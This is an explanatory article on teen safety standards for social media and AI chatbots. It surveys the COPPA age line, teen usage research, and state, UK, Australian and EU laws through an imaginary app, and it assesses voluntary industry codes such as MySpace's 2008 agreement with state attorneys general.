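# Teen safety standards for social media and AI chatbots: industry codes, laws and legal settlements

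## Background: minors, platforms and four kinds of rule

Teen safety standards are rules on how social media platforms and AI chatbots treat users who are old enough to hold an account but are not yet adults. A typical standard covers how a company identifies minors, their default settings, how long and at what hours they can use the service, who can contact them, and what proof of compliance the company must give outsiders. In the United States, companies write some of these rules, legislatures and regulators write others, and a growing number are terms of lawsuit settlements. The largest such settlement is the one that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached on 26 August 2026 with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

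### Children, teenagers and the age of 13

A minor, in most legal settings, is anyone under 18. Online, US practice divides minors at the thirteenth birthday: a child is under 13, and a teen user is a user aged 13 to 17. (The Meta settlement also counts anyone whose stated or predicted age falls in that range.)

The dividing line comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA. Congress passed it in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, issued a detailed rule that took effect in April 2000, according to Mondaq's *FTC Announces Significant Amendments to COPPA* (2025). COPPA applies to operators of services directed to children under 13 and to operators with actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from such children, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They must notify parents, obtain verifiable parental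 consent before collecting a child's data, collect no more than they need and keep it secure. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) tightened several of these duties and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

COPPA allows companies to serve children under 13 but makes it costly. For a general-audience service, the cost arises only once the company knows that a user is a child. Companies have usually responded by setting a minimum age of 13 in their terms of service and asking for a date of birth. A ten-year-old who enters an earlier birth year gets an account as a teenager or an adult, and the company can say it did not know the user was a child.

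According to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the age threshold is 13 because young children may not understand the safety and privacy issues that data collection raises. However, *Why 13*, from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit, traces the number to a negotiation between policymakers and industry rather than to research on adolescent brains. The negotiation started from an existing convention about marketing to under-12s. Ed Markey, who helped to write the law, had wanted parental consent for users of 16 and under. "It was too young and I knew it was too young then," he said of the final figure, in remarks summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

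Many families take the minimum age of 13 for a safety rating, but it comes from a privacy law, COPPA. Research from 2010 that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (2019) found that parents and young people, except for the best educated and most technically adept, did not know that the restriction concerned privacy. COPPA does not cover feeds, notifications or messages from strangers, and its protections end when a user turns 13.

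Other age limits are possible. *Moving the United States into the 21st Century for Children's Online Privacy* explains that Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which rests on the Data Protection Act 2018, protects everyone under 18 and covers any commercial service that minors are likely to use, even if it isn't meant for them. In the United States the debate has moved towards 16. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Anderson, 2026) reported that more people support such a ban than oppose it across the major demographic and partisan groups. Congress has been slower to agree. By the end of June 2026 the House had passed a package of children's online safety bills, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own,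 which covered addictive design, AI chatbots and other issues, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* noted that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

### Platforms, assistants and companions

On a social media platform, people see and respond to each other's posts, usually in a feed that software ranks for each user. A general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, writes its own replies to whatever the user asks. A companion chatbot is designed for ongoing personal or emotional conversation, often in the voice of an invented character. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi are the usual examples.

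These categories overlap. Snapchat and Meta both put chatbots inside their social apps, and a teenager can confide in a general assistant as easily as in a companion. Researchers also group the products differently. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) puts ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI in one category. How products are grouped affects both how to read usage figures and how to draft a rule that applies only to "companions".

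The figures on teenagers' social media use are fairly reliable. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. About nine in ten used YouTube, at least six in ten used TikTok and Instagram, and 55% used Snapchat. Facebook use had fallen to 31%, from 71% a decade earlier. YouTube was used daily by 76%, TikTok by 61%, Instagram by 55% and Snapchat by 46%. Thirty-six percent said they were on at least one of five platforms "almost constantly". Use also differed greatly by age. Three-quarters of those aged 15 to 17 used Instagram, compared with 44% of those aged 13 and 14.

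Common Sense Media (2026), an advocacy and research nonprofit, said in a press release that a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, including television and games. It attributed nearly two of those hours to "feeds built to keep them scrolling".

General assistants have spread quickly. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers had used a chatbot and about three in ten did so daily. ChatGPT was the most used (59%), followed by Gemini (23%) and Meta AI (20%). A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on the same Common Sense survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, reported that 77% of teenagers had used AI chatbots or companions in their free time and 47% used them at least weekly. Part of the rise may come from the different question. The survey also shows that a minimum age achieves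 little when nobody checks it. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used one.

Most of this use is practical. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 57% of teenagers use chatbots to search for information and 54% for schoolwork, compared with 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a separate survey from March, found more personal use. Among AI users, 39% of those aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17 said they had ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Only 5% of all the 9- to 17-year-olds surveyed would take such a problem to a chatbot first.

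Estimates of use vary most for companion chatbots. The best-known figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which found that 72% of teenagers had used one and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that this covered tools like ChatGPT as well as dedicated apps. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high that some respondents might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. The Pew survey, which asked about products by name, found that 9% used Character.AI. That figure may be out of date, since Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, a month after the fieldwork ended, as Robb later noted. These figures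 suggest that about one teenager in ten had used the leading dedicated companion app, while a much larger and poorly measured group uses general assistants as companions.

### Four kinds of rule

The rules that govern these products differ in who writes them, whom they bind and what happens when a company breaks them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
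| Voluntary code | A company or an industry group | Companies that choose to adopt it | Nobody directly, though authorities can sue over a broken public promise as deception |
| Legally backed code | Industry or a regulator, under powers in a statute | The companies that the statute or the code covers | The regulator |
| Statute | A legislature | Every company that fits its definitions | Whoever the statute names: an agency, attorneys general, sometimes private individuals |
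| Settlement | The two sides of a lawsuit | Only the parties that sign | The parties, through the court if it has entered the terms as an order |

A voluntary code is the quickest to write and the easiest to withdraw. Codes backed by law are less familiar to American readers, although COPPA provides for a version of them. An industry group can submit its own guidelines to the FTC for approval as a "safe harbor" program, and a company that follows an approved program counts as complying with the COPPA rule. White & Case's *Unpacking the FTC's COPPA amendments* (2025) lists separate compliance deadlines for some arrangements, including safe harbor programs. In Britain, the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, wrote the code and takes it into account when enforcing data protection law. In Australia, industry bodies draft codes that the online safety regulator, the eSafety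 Commissioner, can register and enforce.

Settlements have become important in the United States because of state attorneys general. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected by voters in most states, who can sue companies on behalf of the state's public. These suits usually rely on the state's consumer protection law and do not require an injured client. When dozens of attorneys general sue the same company together, their demands start to resemble national regulation.

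An ordinary settlement is a contract, so a party that suspects a breach generally has to bring a claim under it. In a consent judgment, a court enters the agreed terms as its own order. The attorney general can return to that court, which can compel the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. The company usually admits no wrongdoing, and the court does not rule on whether the allegations were true. A consent judgment is detailed and enforceable against the company that signed it, but it does not directly bind competitors.

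### Why plaintiffs attack design

Two bodies of US law shape all four kinds of rule. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It generally protects a platform from liability for what its users post and for removing posts in good faith. It does not cover material that the company itself creates, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers a chatbot's replies.

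The First Amendment bars federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech. Minors have that right too, and the Supreme Court has recognised that how a platform selects and arranges posts can be its own speech. The amendment does not bind private companies, so a company can adopt, or accept in a settlement, a limit that courts might strike down in a statute.

A parent or attorney general who sues over harmful videos faces both barriers. Plaintiffs have therefore based their cases on the product, including its endless feed, nighttime notifications and weak age checks, and on what the company told the public about these features. They argue that the company sold a defective product or misled its customers, whatever the videos showed. The companies answer that a feed is a way of presenting speech, so a complaint about the feed is a complaint about content. The plaintiffs' focus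 on the product also explains why the resulting standards cover hours, defaults and age checks far more than which posts a teenager may see.

### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt is the best-known advocate of the view that social media harms teenagers. In spring 2026 he restated his case in an essay that set out seven lines of evidence. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026), called that essay a victory lap and argued that new Pew data undercut the panic. The studies behind this dispute use similar methods but reach different results.

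Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, followed 11,876 US children for three years from the age of nine or ten. They compared each child's use each year with that child's own average, which removes lasting differences between families. When use rose above a child's average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, with coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in the two intervals where the link appeared. Symptoms did not predict later use. The associations are small, and a change in the same year, such as a new school or a divorce, could still explain both. Most participants were under 13 for most of the study, so the result applies more to children whom the platforms formally exclude than to teen users.

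Qiqi Cheng and colleagues (2025), at the University of Manchester, tracked about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. They found no evidence, in girls or in boys, that heavier social media use led to more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later. Experiments have not settled the question. Christopher Ferguson (2024), in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link with Mental Health*, pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of d = 0.088, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his collaborators object that the pool mixes very short breaks from social media, when people may feel worse because they miss it, with longer breaks that do help. Some findings even link social media use to benefits. Hales, in *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem*, reports from a three-year study of 653 teenagers that early use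 was associated with higher self-esteem in girls.

The average effect on depressive symptoms is probably small and may be nil. This makes the case for a daily time cap weaker than the public debate suggests, although a small average can hide serious harm to a minority. Studies of depressive symptoms are also the wrong way to judge a rule that stops adult strangers from messaging a 14-year-old. Some lawsuits don't depend on the effect either, because although an individual who claims an injury has to prove its cause, an attorney general who alleges deception can win by showing that the company misled the public about its product.

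Research on chatbots is much newer. In the March 2026 Common Sense survey, 54% of young people who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media cautions that a single survey cannot show whether AI use makes young people lonely or lonely young people turn to AI.

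## Finding which laws and legally backed codes apply

Teen safety laws generally apply because of where a user lives and what the product does. The location of the company's head office rarely matters. A company can find its obligations in five steps:

1. List the places where users live, counting each US state separately.
2. List the features that legal definitions depend on: personalised feeds, public posting, direct messages, notifications, adult material and AI chatbots.
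3. Compare those features, and the number of users, with each law's definitions and exemptions.
4. For each law that fits, note the age line, the duties and the start date.
5. Find out whether a court has blocked the law, and if so which parts and for which companies.

Clipwell is an imaginary video-sharing app with 20 million monthly users, including 2 million teenagers and 9 million people living in the EU. Users post short videos in public, follow one another and exchange direct messages. They spend 70% of their time in the app on a personalised feed. The app sends notifications at all hours, and an AI character answers users' messages. Clipwell's terms set a minimum age of 13 and ban pornography, but the sign-up form requires only a date of birth. The app operates in New York, California, the UK, Australia and the EU, and its owner does not belong to any trade association.

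### New York

Clipwell's feed brings it under New York's SAFE for Kids Act, whose restrictions start on 25 January 2027. The state attorney general issued the final rules on 28 July 2026. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), the Act covers feeds of user-generated content that a platform personalises using information about the user or device. Chronological feeds and posts from accounts the user follows generally fall outside it. A platform comes under the Act if its monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds. Clipwell is too large for the Act's exemption. According to the law firm Lowenstein, the exemption applies to a platform with fewer than 5 million monthly active users, or fewer than 20,000 users who are minors, as long as minors are not its main audience.

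Under the Act, Clipwell can show a New York user a personalised feed only after an approved age assurance method has classed the user as an adult or a parent has given verifiable consent. It also needs a parent's consent to send a minor notifications about the feed between midnight and 6 a.m. If no parent consents, Clipwell must still let the minor use the app with a different feed. Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act* (2026) describes this feed as posts from accounts the user follows or selects, in a set sequence such as chronological order.

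Lowenstein describes the protected group as users the operator actually knows are under 18, which sounds like COPPA's knowledge test. But not knowing a user's age protects a company much less in New York than under COPPA, because the feed restriction covers every user whose age the company has not established.

The rules let a company choose its method of age assurance but cap its error rate. The method may wrongly class as adults no more than 0.1% of children aged 7 and under, 1% of those aged 8 to 13, 2% of those aged 14 and 15, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. It must also detect at least 98% of attempts to circumvent it. An accredited third party must test and certify each method every year, and the company must keep the results for at least ten years. Clipwell's date-of-birth form would not qualify because the rules do not accept self-declared ages.

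Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000. If a court counted each affected minor as one violation, showing unlawful feeds to 10,000 minors could cost Clipwell up to $50 million.

### California

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, resembles New York's law and is already partly in force. According to Ungovr, which tracks age-verification laws, platforms must get verifiable parental consent before users they know are under 18 can have addictive feeds, most notifications at night and during school hours, or any change from the default privacy settings. Only the state attorney general can sue. From 1 January 2027, platforms must also establish users' ages. The attorney general has until the same date to write the rules for those checks, so companies may have very little time to adapt.

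NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, challenged the law in court. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed most of it to take effect while the case continues, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025). EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* lists the surviving provisions, which include the feed restriction and a private-account default that stops strangers from contacting minors. The court blocked a default that hides likes and comments. It declined to rule on the age checks because the rules for them had not been written, according to the headline of Biometric Update's *California age verification rules can't violate the Constitution until they're written*.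 The status of the notification limits is less certain, since a trial judge had blocked them in December 2024.

A second Californian law, AB 1043, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the makers of operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, and to send apps a signal giving the user's age band: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. Clipwell would have to request the signal when a user downloads and opens the app. The law does not require anyone to verify the age entered, so a child who sets up a phone alone can still lie. But a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age band, so it cannot use the defence that COPPA allows general-audience services, that they did not know a user was a child. The penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

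Large platforms have asked for something similar. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban* that Meta wants "a single reliable age signal" from the operating system or app store. This would spare users repeated checks and move much of the work, and the blame for mistakes, from Meta to Apple and Google.

Clipwell also has to track California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, an older law that NetChoice has challenged in court since 2022. On 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit narrowed the order blocking it. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the judges found that NetChoice had not justified blocking the age-estimation provision on its face, but they left the challenged data-use restrictions and the ban on manipulative design blocked. The case then went back to the trial court.

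### Virginia and the app-store laws

Suppose Clipwell now expands to Virginia. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) describes two duties under the state's SB 854. A social media platform must use "commercially reasonable methods" to determine whether a user is under 16, and it must limit users under 16 to one hour a day on each service. A parent can change the limit. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time‑limit law for minors blocked* (2026) lists exemptions for platforms devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment, e-commerce or gaming, among others, and a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation.

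The law was due to start on 1 January 2026, and the state attorney general, Jay Jones, said his office would fully enforce it. NetChoice, which had sued in November 2025, won a preliminary injunction on First Amendment grounds on 27 February 2026. Virginia appealed four days later. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* reports that a Fourth Circuit panel then voted two to one against lifting the injunction during the appeal.

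The injunction only stops Virginia from enforcing the law against NetChoice's members, though headlines called the law "blocked". Clipwell is not a member, so Virginia could still enforce the law against it. If Virginia sued, Clipwell could cite the ruling. It could also ask for its own injunction.

Several other states have passed laws regulating app stores instead. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed. These laws require a store to verify each account holder's age category, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and pass the age category to the developer. Verification and parental consent go beyond what AB 1043 requires. Developers must also give their apps an age rating and use the age information they receive. Texas planned to enforce its law from 1 January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it nine days earlier and the state appealed.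 The main duties were due to take effect in May 2026 in Utah and July 2026 in Louisiana.

### Would Congress override the states?

Three main federal bills would affect Clipwell. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent certain harms to minors. COPPA 2.0 would extend COPPA's privacy protections to users under 17 and prohibit targeted advertising to them. The App Store Accountability Act would apply Utah and Texas's approach nationwide. The House package and the Senate committee's proposals compete, so the two chambers still have to agree on a text.

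The main disagreement is over how far federal law should override state law. The Senate's 2025 version of the Kids Online Safety Act would set a minimum and let states protect minors more strictly. The House version of December 2025 dropped the general duty of care and would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Wording that broad would threaten New York's and California's feed restrictions, perhaps even if federal law did not replace them with anything equivalent. Clipwell would be unwise to delay its work for January 2027 in the hope that Congress acts first.

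### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services of any size that have users in the UK and let people share content with each other. Clipwell must first assess whether children (anyone under 18) are likely to use it. They clearly are, so it must then assess and reduce the risks to them. These duties have applied since 25 July 2025.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets out the details in codes. It submits each draft to the responsible minister, who lays it before Parliament, and the code can take effect unless either House rejects it within 40 days. Ofcom enforces the duties in the Act rather than the codes themselves. Following a code is the safest way to meet a duty, because a company that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying with the matching duty. A company can choose other measures, but then it has to show that they achieve what the Act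 requires.

The children's codes deal with content more directly than the American laws do. They are meant to keep children from seeing any pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Clipwell bans pornography, but its feed could still recommend self-harm videos. If its assessment finds a medium or high risk of that, the codes call for "highly effective" age assurance and a feed that filters out such videos for children. A separate code on illegal content covers grooming and includes default limits on who can message a child.

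The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Early fines were far lower, such as the £1 million Ofcom imposed in December 2025 on AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, for inadequate age checks. The data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for misusing children's data. Britain consulted in 2026 on a minimum age for social media, so the age thresholds that apply to Clipwell may change.

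### Australia's minimum age for accounts

Australia has the strictest age limit on Clipwell's list. Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has named ten services it considers covered, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit. Clipwell isn't among them, but eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* explains that the law applies to any service that meets its criteria. Social interaction must be a significant purpose of the service, users must be able to interact and post, and the service must have a recommendation or logged-in feature as defined in the rules. Clipwell meets all these criteria. The law has exclusions for online games and standalone messaging apps, and no penalties for children or parents.

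eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* covered only the first half of December, and Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026) later reported about 300,000 more. These are counts of accounts, and one teenager may have several or open another the next day.

Surveys of children give a better measure. eSafety reports that, in a study following more than 4,000 children and their families, the share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% before the law to 42.1% three months after it began. Use of social media with or without an account fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because the law restricts accounts and children can still watch some videos without logging in. Most children who had accounts before the law kept them or opened new ones, and the regulator cites weak age checks as the main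 reason.

The share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds became less aware of what their children were using. Later figures suggest that change did not speed up much. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a study which found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds still used social media six months after the law began. This group is older than the one in the regulator's study, so the two figures do not show a rebound. Data from August show that teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point.

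To win a penalty in court, the regulator must show that a company failed to take reasonable steps, and low compliance among children does not prove this on its own. The test means examining which steps were available, how well they work, what they cost and which ones the company took. The regulator has therefore concentrated on what companies did. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* criticised platforms for letting children repeat the same age check until they passed, and for inviting users who had already declared an age under 16 to try for a different result. Clipwell could avoid both practices cheaply.

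In March 2026 the regulator said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. On 19 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected all five to face action in the Federal Court, but a day later Stanciuc noted that nobody had filed a case yet. The companies say they are complying, and Meta says it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts.

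Meanwhile, the maximum penalty has grown. Australian law sets it in penalty units, whose dollar value rises over time, so the original maximum of 150,000 units rose from A$49.5 million to A$54.6 million by July 2026. The government then promised to double the maximum. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law* put the doubled maximum at A$99 million, using the older unit value. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026) that the maximum was A$109.2 million by October. The regulator had also gained the power to demand documents from platforms and to question current and former staff.

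Reddit and a libertarian advocacy group have challenged the law in the High Court, Australia's highest court, which began hearing the case on 3 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reported that Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate". A pending challenge does not suspend the law, so Clipwell still has to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

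### Australia's registered codes

Clipwell has to check a separate set of rules for users who are 16 or 17 and for its AI character. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) describes nine codes that industry drafted to protect under-18s from pornography, high-impact violence and material that instructs people in self-harm or disordered eating. The codes cover services including search engines, app stores, social media and AI companions. Three took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026.

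Industry writes these codes, but the regulator registers a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". According to eSafety, the Commissioner told the drafters in April 2025 that none of their codes met this requirement and gave them until 20 May to submit better ones. Once registered, a code is mandatory for every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help draft it.

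The regulator usually starts enforcement with a direction to comply, and a company that disobeys it risks a court-ordered penalty. In July 2026, the maximum penalty for breaching the codes was A$54.6 million. The regulator can also issue warnings and infringement notices or accept a binding undertaking.

Clipwell's obligations depend on what it allows. A social media service has to check ages if its rules let users share pornography or self-harm material. Clipwell can avoid that particular check by banning both and enforcing the ban. If a service needs a check, the codes let it choose the method and do not require government identity documents.

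The codes similarly require a companion chatbot either to be unable to generate sexually explicit and other restricted material or to have appropriate age assurance. Clipwell's AI character therefore needs reliable content limits or an age check, whatever the rest of the app does. Companion chatbots must also provide crisis and mental health information.

eSafety questioned four companion services and found that none had meaningful age checks, while three did not direct users to crisis support when they detected talk of self-harm. Character.AI later introduced age assurance in Australia and removed chat from its under-18 version. Chub AI withdrew from the country. Nomi promised further checks, and Chai put its chats behind a subscription, which makes access harder for a child but does not establish anyone's age. The regulator had sent its questions in October 2025, months before the codes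 took effect, so some of these changes may owe more to its scrutiny, or to pressure in the United States, than to the codes themselves. The audience is also fairly small so far. In the regulator's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion.

The enforcement record is short. The first action under the new codes was a direction to comply, issued to an Argentina-based "nudify" service, which uses AI to make fake nude images. eSafety says the service had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month and had not answered the regulator's earlier approaches. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists a second case about missing age checks in June 2026 and one in November about a company that had failed to assess its risks.

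One result under the older Australian codes and standards, which deal with unlawful material, is closer to Clipwell's concerns. In August 2026 the games platform Roblox gave an undertaking about its duties to prevent adults from contacting under-16s without a parent's consent, make those children's accounts private by default, and provide easy reporting tools. The first civil penalty case under those rules began in July, against the messaging service Telegram over terrorist material. It was still before the court according to the regulator's November list.

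### The European Union

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. It also bans advertising to minors based on profiling. Small companies are generally exempt, but Clipwell, with 9 million users in the EU, is now too large to qualify. The European Commission supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Clipwell has fewer, so a national regulator would normally supervise it.

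In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what Article 28 requires. They recommend private accounts by default for minors, feeds that depend less on tracking behaviour, settings that turn off autoplay and push notifications, and safeguards on AI chatbots built into platforms. They recommend strict age verification for high-risk services such as pornography, and for cases where national law sets a minimum age, so Clipwell also has to check each member state's law.

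The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and unlike a British code, they do not guarantee that a company that follows them has complied with the law. But the Commission uses them as its benchmark for judging whether a platform has met its binding duty under Article 28. Breaching that duty can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, did not concern minors. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, relying mainly on its extra duties for very large platforms. The biggest European penalties over teenagers' default settings came earlier, under privacy law. Ireland's data protection regulator fined Instagram €405 million in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023, in both cases partly because the company had made children's accounts public by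 default. Based on these cases, Clipwell's public accounts are its most urgent problem in Europe.

### The duties side by side

| Rule | Age line | Age-check duty | Design duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York SAFE for Kids Act, from 25 January 2027 | 18 | Certified method before showing a personalised feed | No personalised feed or night notifications for minors without parental consent | $5,000 per violation |
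| California SB 976, partly in force | 18 | From 1 January 2027, under state rules | No addictive feed without parental consent; private accounts by default | No fixed amount in the statute |
| California AB 1043, from 1 January 2027 | Four age bands | Request and use the device's age signal | None | $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if intentional |
| Virginia SB 854, blocked for NetChoice members | 16 | Commercially reasonable method | One hour a day unless a parent changes it | $7,500 per violation |
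| UK Online Safety Act and children's codes | 18 | Highly effective method where the risk calls for it | Keep the most harmful content out of children's feeds | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Australian minimum age law | 16 | Reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts | None | A$109.2 million |
| Australian age-restricted material codes | 18 | Required for higher-risk services | Limit exposure to restricted material; crisis information from companion chatbots | A$54.6 million |
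| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | 18 | In proportion to risk | High level of privacy, safety and security; guidelines recommend private accounts | 6% of worldwide turnover |

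## Judging what a voluntary code commits a company to

Clipwell could also adopt standards that no law imposes, by publishing its own rules for teenagers, joining a rating scheme or promising to follow a technical standard. How much these commitments bind the company depends on whether the duties are specific, who measures compliance, whether anyone publishes the results, and what happens if the company breaches them or withdraws. For each of these four tests, the table gives invented wording for Clipwell's own code that fails, followed by wording that passes.

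| Test | Wording that fails | Wording that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duty | "Teenagers get age-appropriate privacy." | "Every teen user's account is private unless a supervising parent changes the setting." |
| Measurement | "We regularly review our protections." | "Each year an outside firm opens 500 test accounts with teenage birth dates." |
| Publication | "We share what we learn with partners." | "The firm publishes its full results within 60 days." |
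| Breach or withdrawal | "We may update these commitments." | "If more than 1% of test accounts are public, Clipwell loses the scheme's badge. It must give a year's notice before leaving." |

Precise promises are also the easiest to enforce through a deception suit. An investigator could disprove the first promise in the right-hand column by finding a few public teenage accounts, but almost nothing would disprove "age-appropriate privacy". This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer vague wording.

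### MySpace and the attorneys general

The first big American attempt came in January 2008, when MySpace, then the leading social network, issued a joint statement with the attorneys general of 49 states (all but Texas) and the District of Columbia. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008) includes the text as an appendix.

Much of the statement was specific, listing 63 measures that MySpace was implementing. For example, users under 16 automatically got private profiles, and adults could not add them as friends without knowing their last name or email address. A second list covered what the statement called MySpace's "current plans", which included making the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default and creating a registry where parents could enter a child's email address to block it from the site. North Carolina's attorney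 general, Roy Cooper, announced both as changes that MySpace had agreed to develop, but a company can change its plans without breaking a promise.

The arrangements for checking were much narrower. MySpace promised to use its "best efforts" to acknowledge complaints within 24 hours, and said it would tell users within 72 hours what it had done about inappropriate content. It would also pay an Independent Examiner, approved by the attorneys general, to report to them for two years on how it handled complaints. The examiner did not have to check whether teenagers' profiles were private. The statement did not require anyone to publish the reports, and it set no penalty for a breach.

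The attorneys general wanted age verification most, but MySpace promised only to organise a task force on it. The task force's final report, dated 31 December 2008, did not endorse any single technology. Facebook followed MySpace in 2008, accepting many of the same principles in its own *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Sites Safety*.

### The EU's Safer Social Networking Principles

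Europe's version was measured much better. In February 2009, 17 companies, including Facebook, MySpace and YouTube, agreed a set of principles with the European Commission. Collier's *Pact for solid social Web safety measures in Europe* (2009) reported that they were to put safeguards in place by April, including prominent buttons for reporting abuse and profiles for under-18s that were private by default and did not appear in searches. Estonia's Rate.ee and Spain's Tuenti joined in June, according to Collier's *2 more sites sign on to Euro safe social networking* (2009).

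Each company declared how it would apply the principles, and the Commission then asked outside researchers to check. Staksrud and Lobe's *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking Principles*, the first assessment, compared 19 of these declarations with 25 live services, which national testers tested in their original languages. According to Out-Law News, 19 of the 25 sites had links for reporting abuse, but only nine of the 22 sites that testers sent complaints to replied, a problem that checking for links alone would have missed.

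Viviane Reding, the responsible commissioner, responded that minors' profiles needed to be private by default, as the principles already provided. A second assessment in 2011 covered 14 networks, and Donoso (2011), *Results of the Assessment of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking*, contains a test report on each. Only two, Bebo and MySpace, made minors' profiles visible just to approved contacts by default, according to the Benton Institute's *EC Pressing Social Networks On Privacy, Kids' Safety*. Facebook, which had signed both the American and the European texts, did not. The attorneys general may have contributed to MySpace's result, although Bebo had the same default without being a party to their statement.

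A later round of tests covered video, photo, gaming and blogging sites. MediaLaws reported that every site offered a shorter, child-friendly version of its terms but also let anyone send a minor a friend request. Rewriting terms costs a company very little, whereas restricting friend requests slows the growth of its network.

The European principles did fairly well on the first three tests. The duties were reasonably clear, outsiders tested the live product, and the Commission published the results with the companies' names. But a company that failed faced only criticism. Neelie Kroes, who took over the subject from Reding, said she was "disappointed", according to the European Commission's *Digital Agenda*, and the Commission began a review of its self-regulatory agreements. In 2025 the Commission was still recommending private accounts for minors, by then in its guidelines on a binding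 law.

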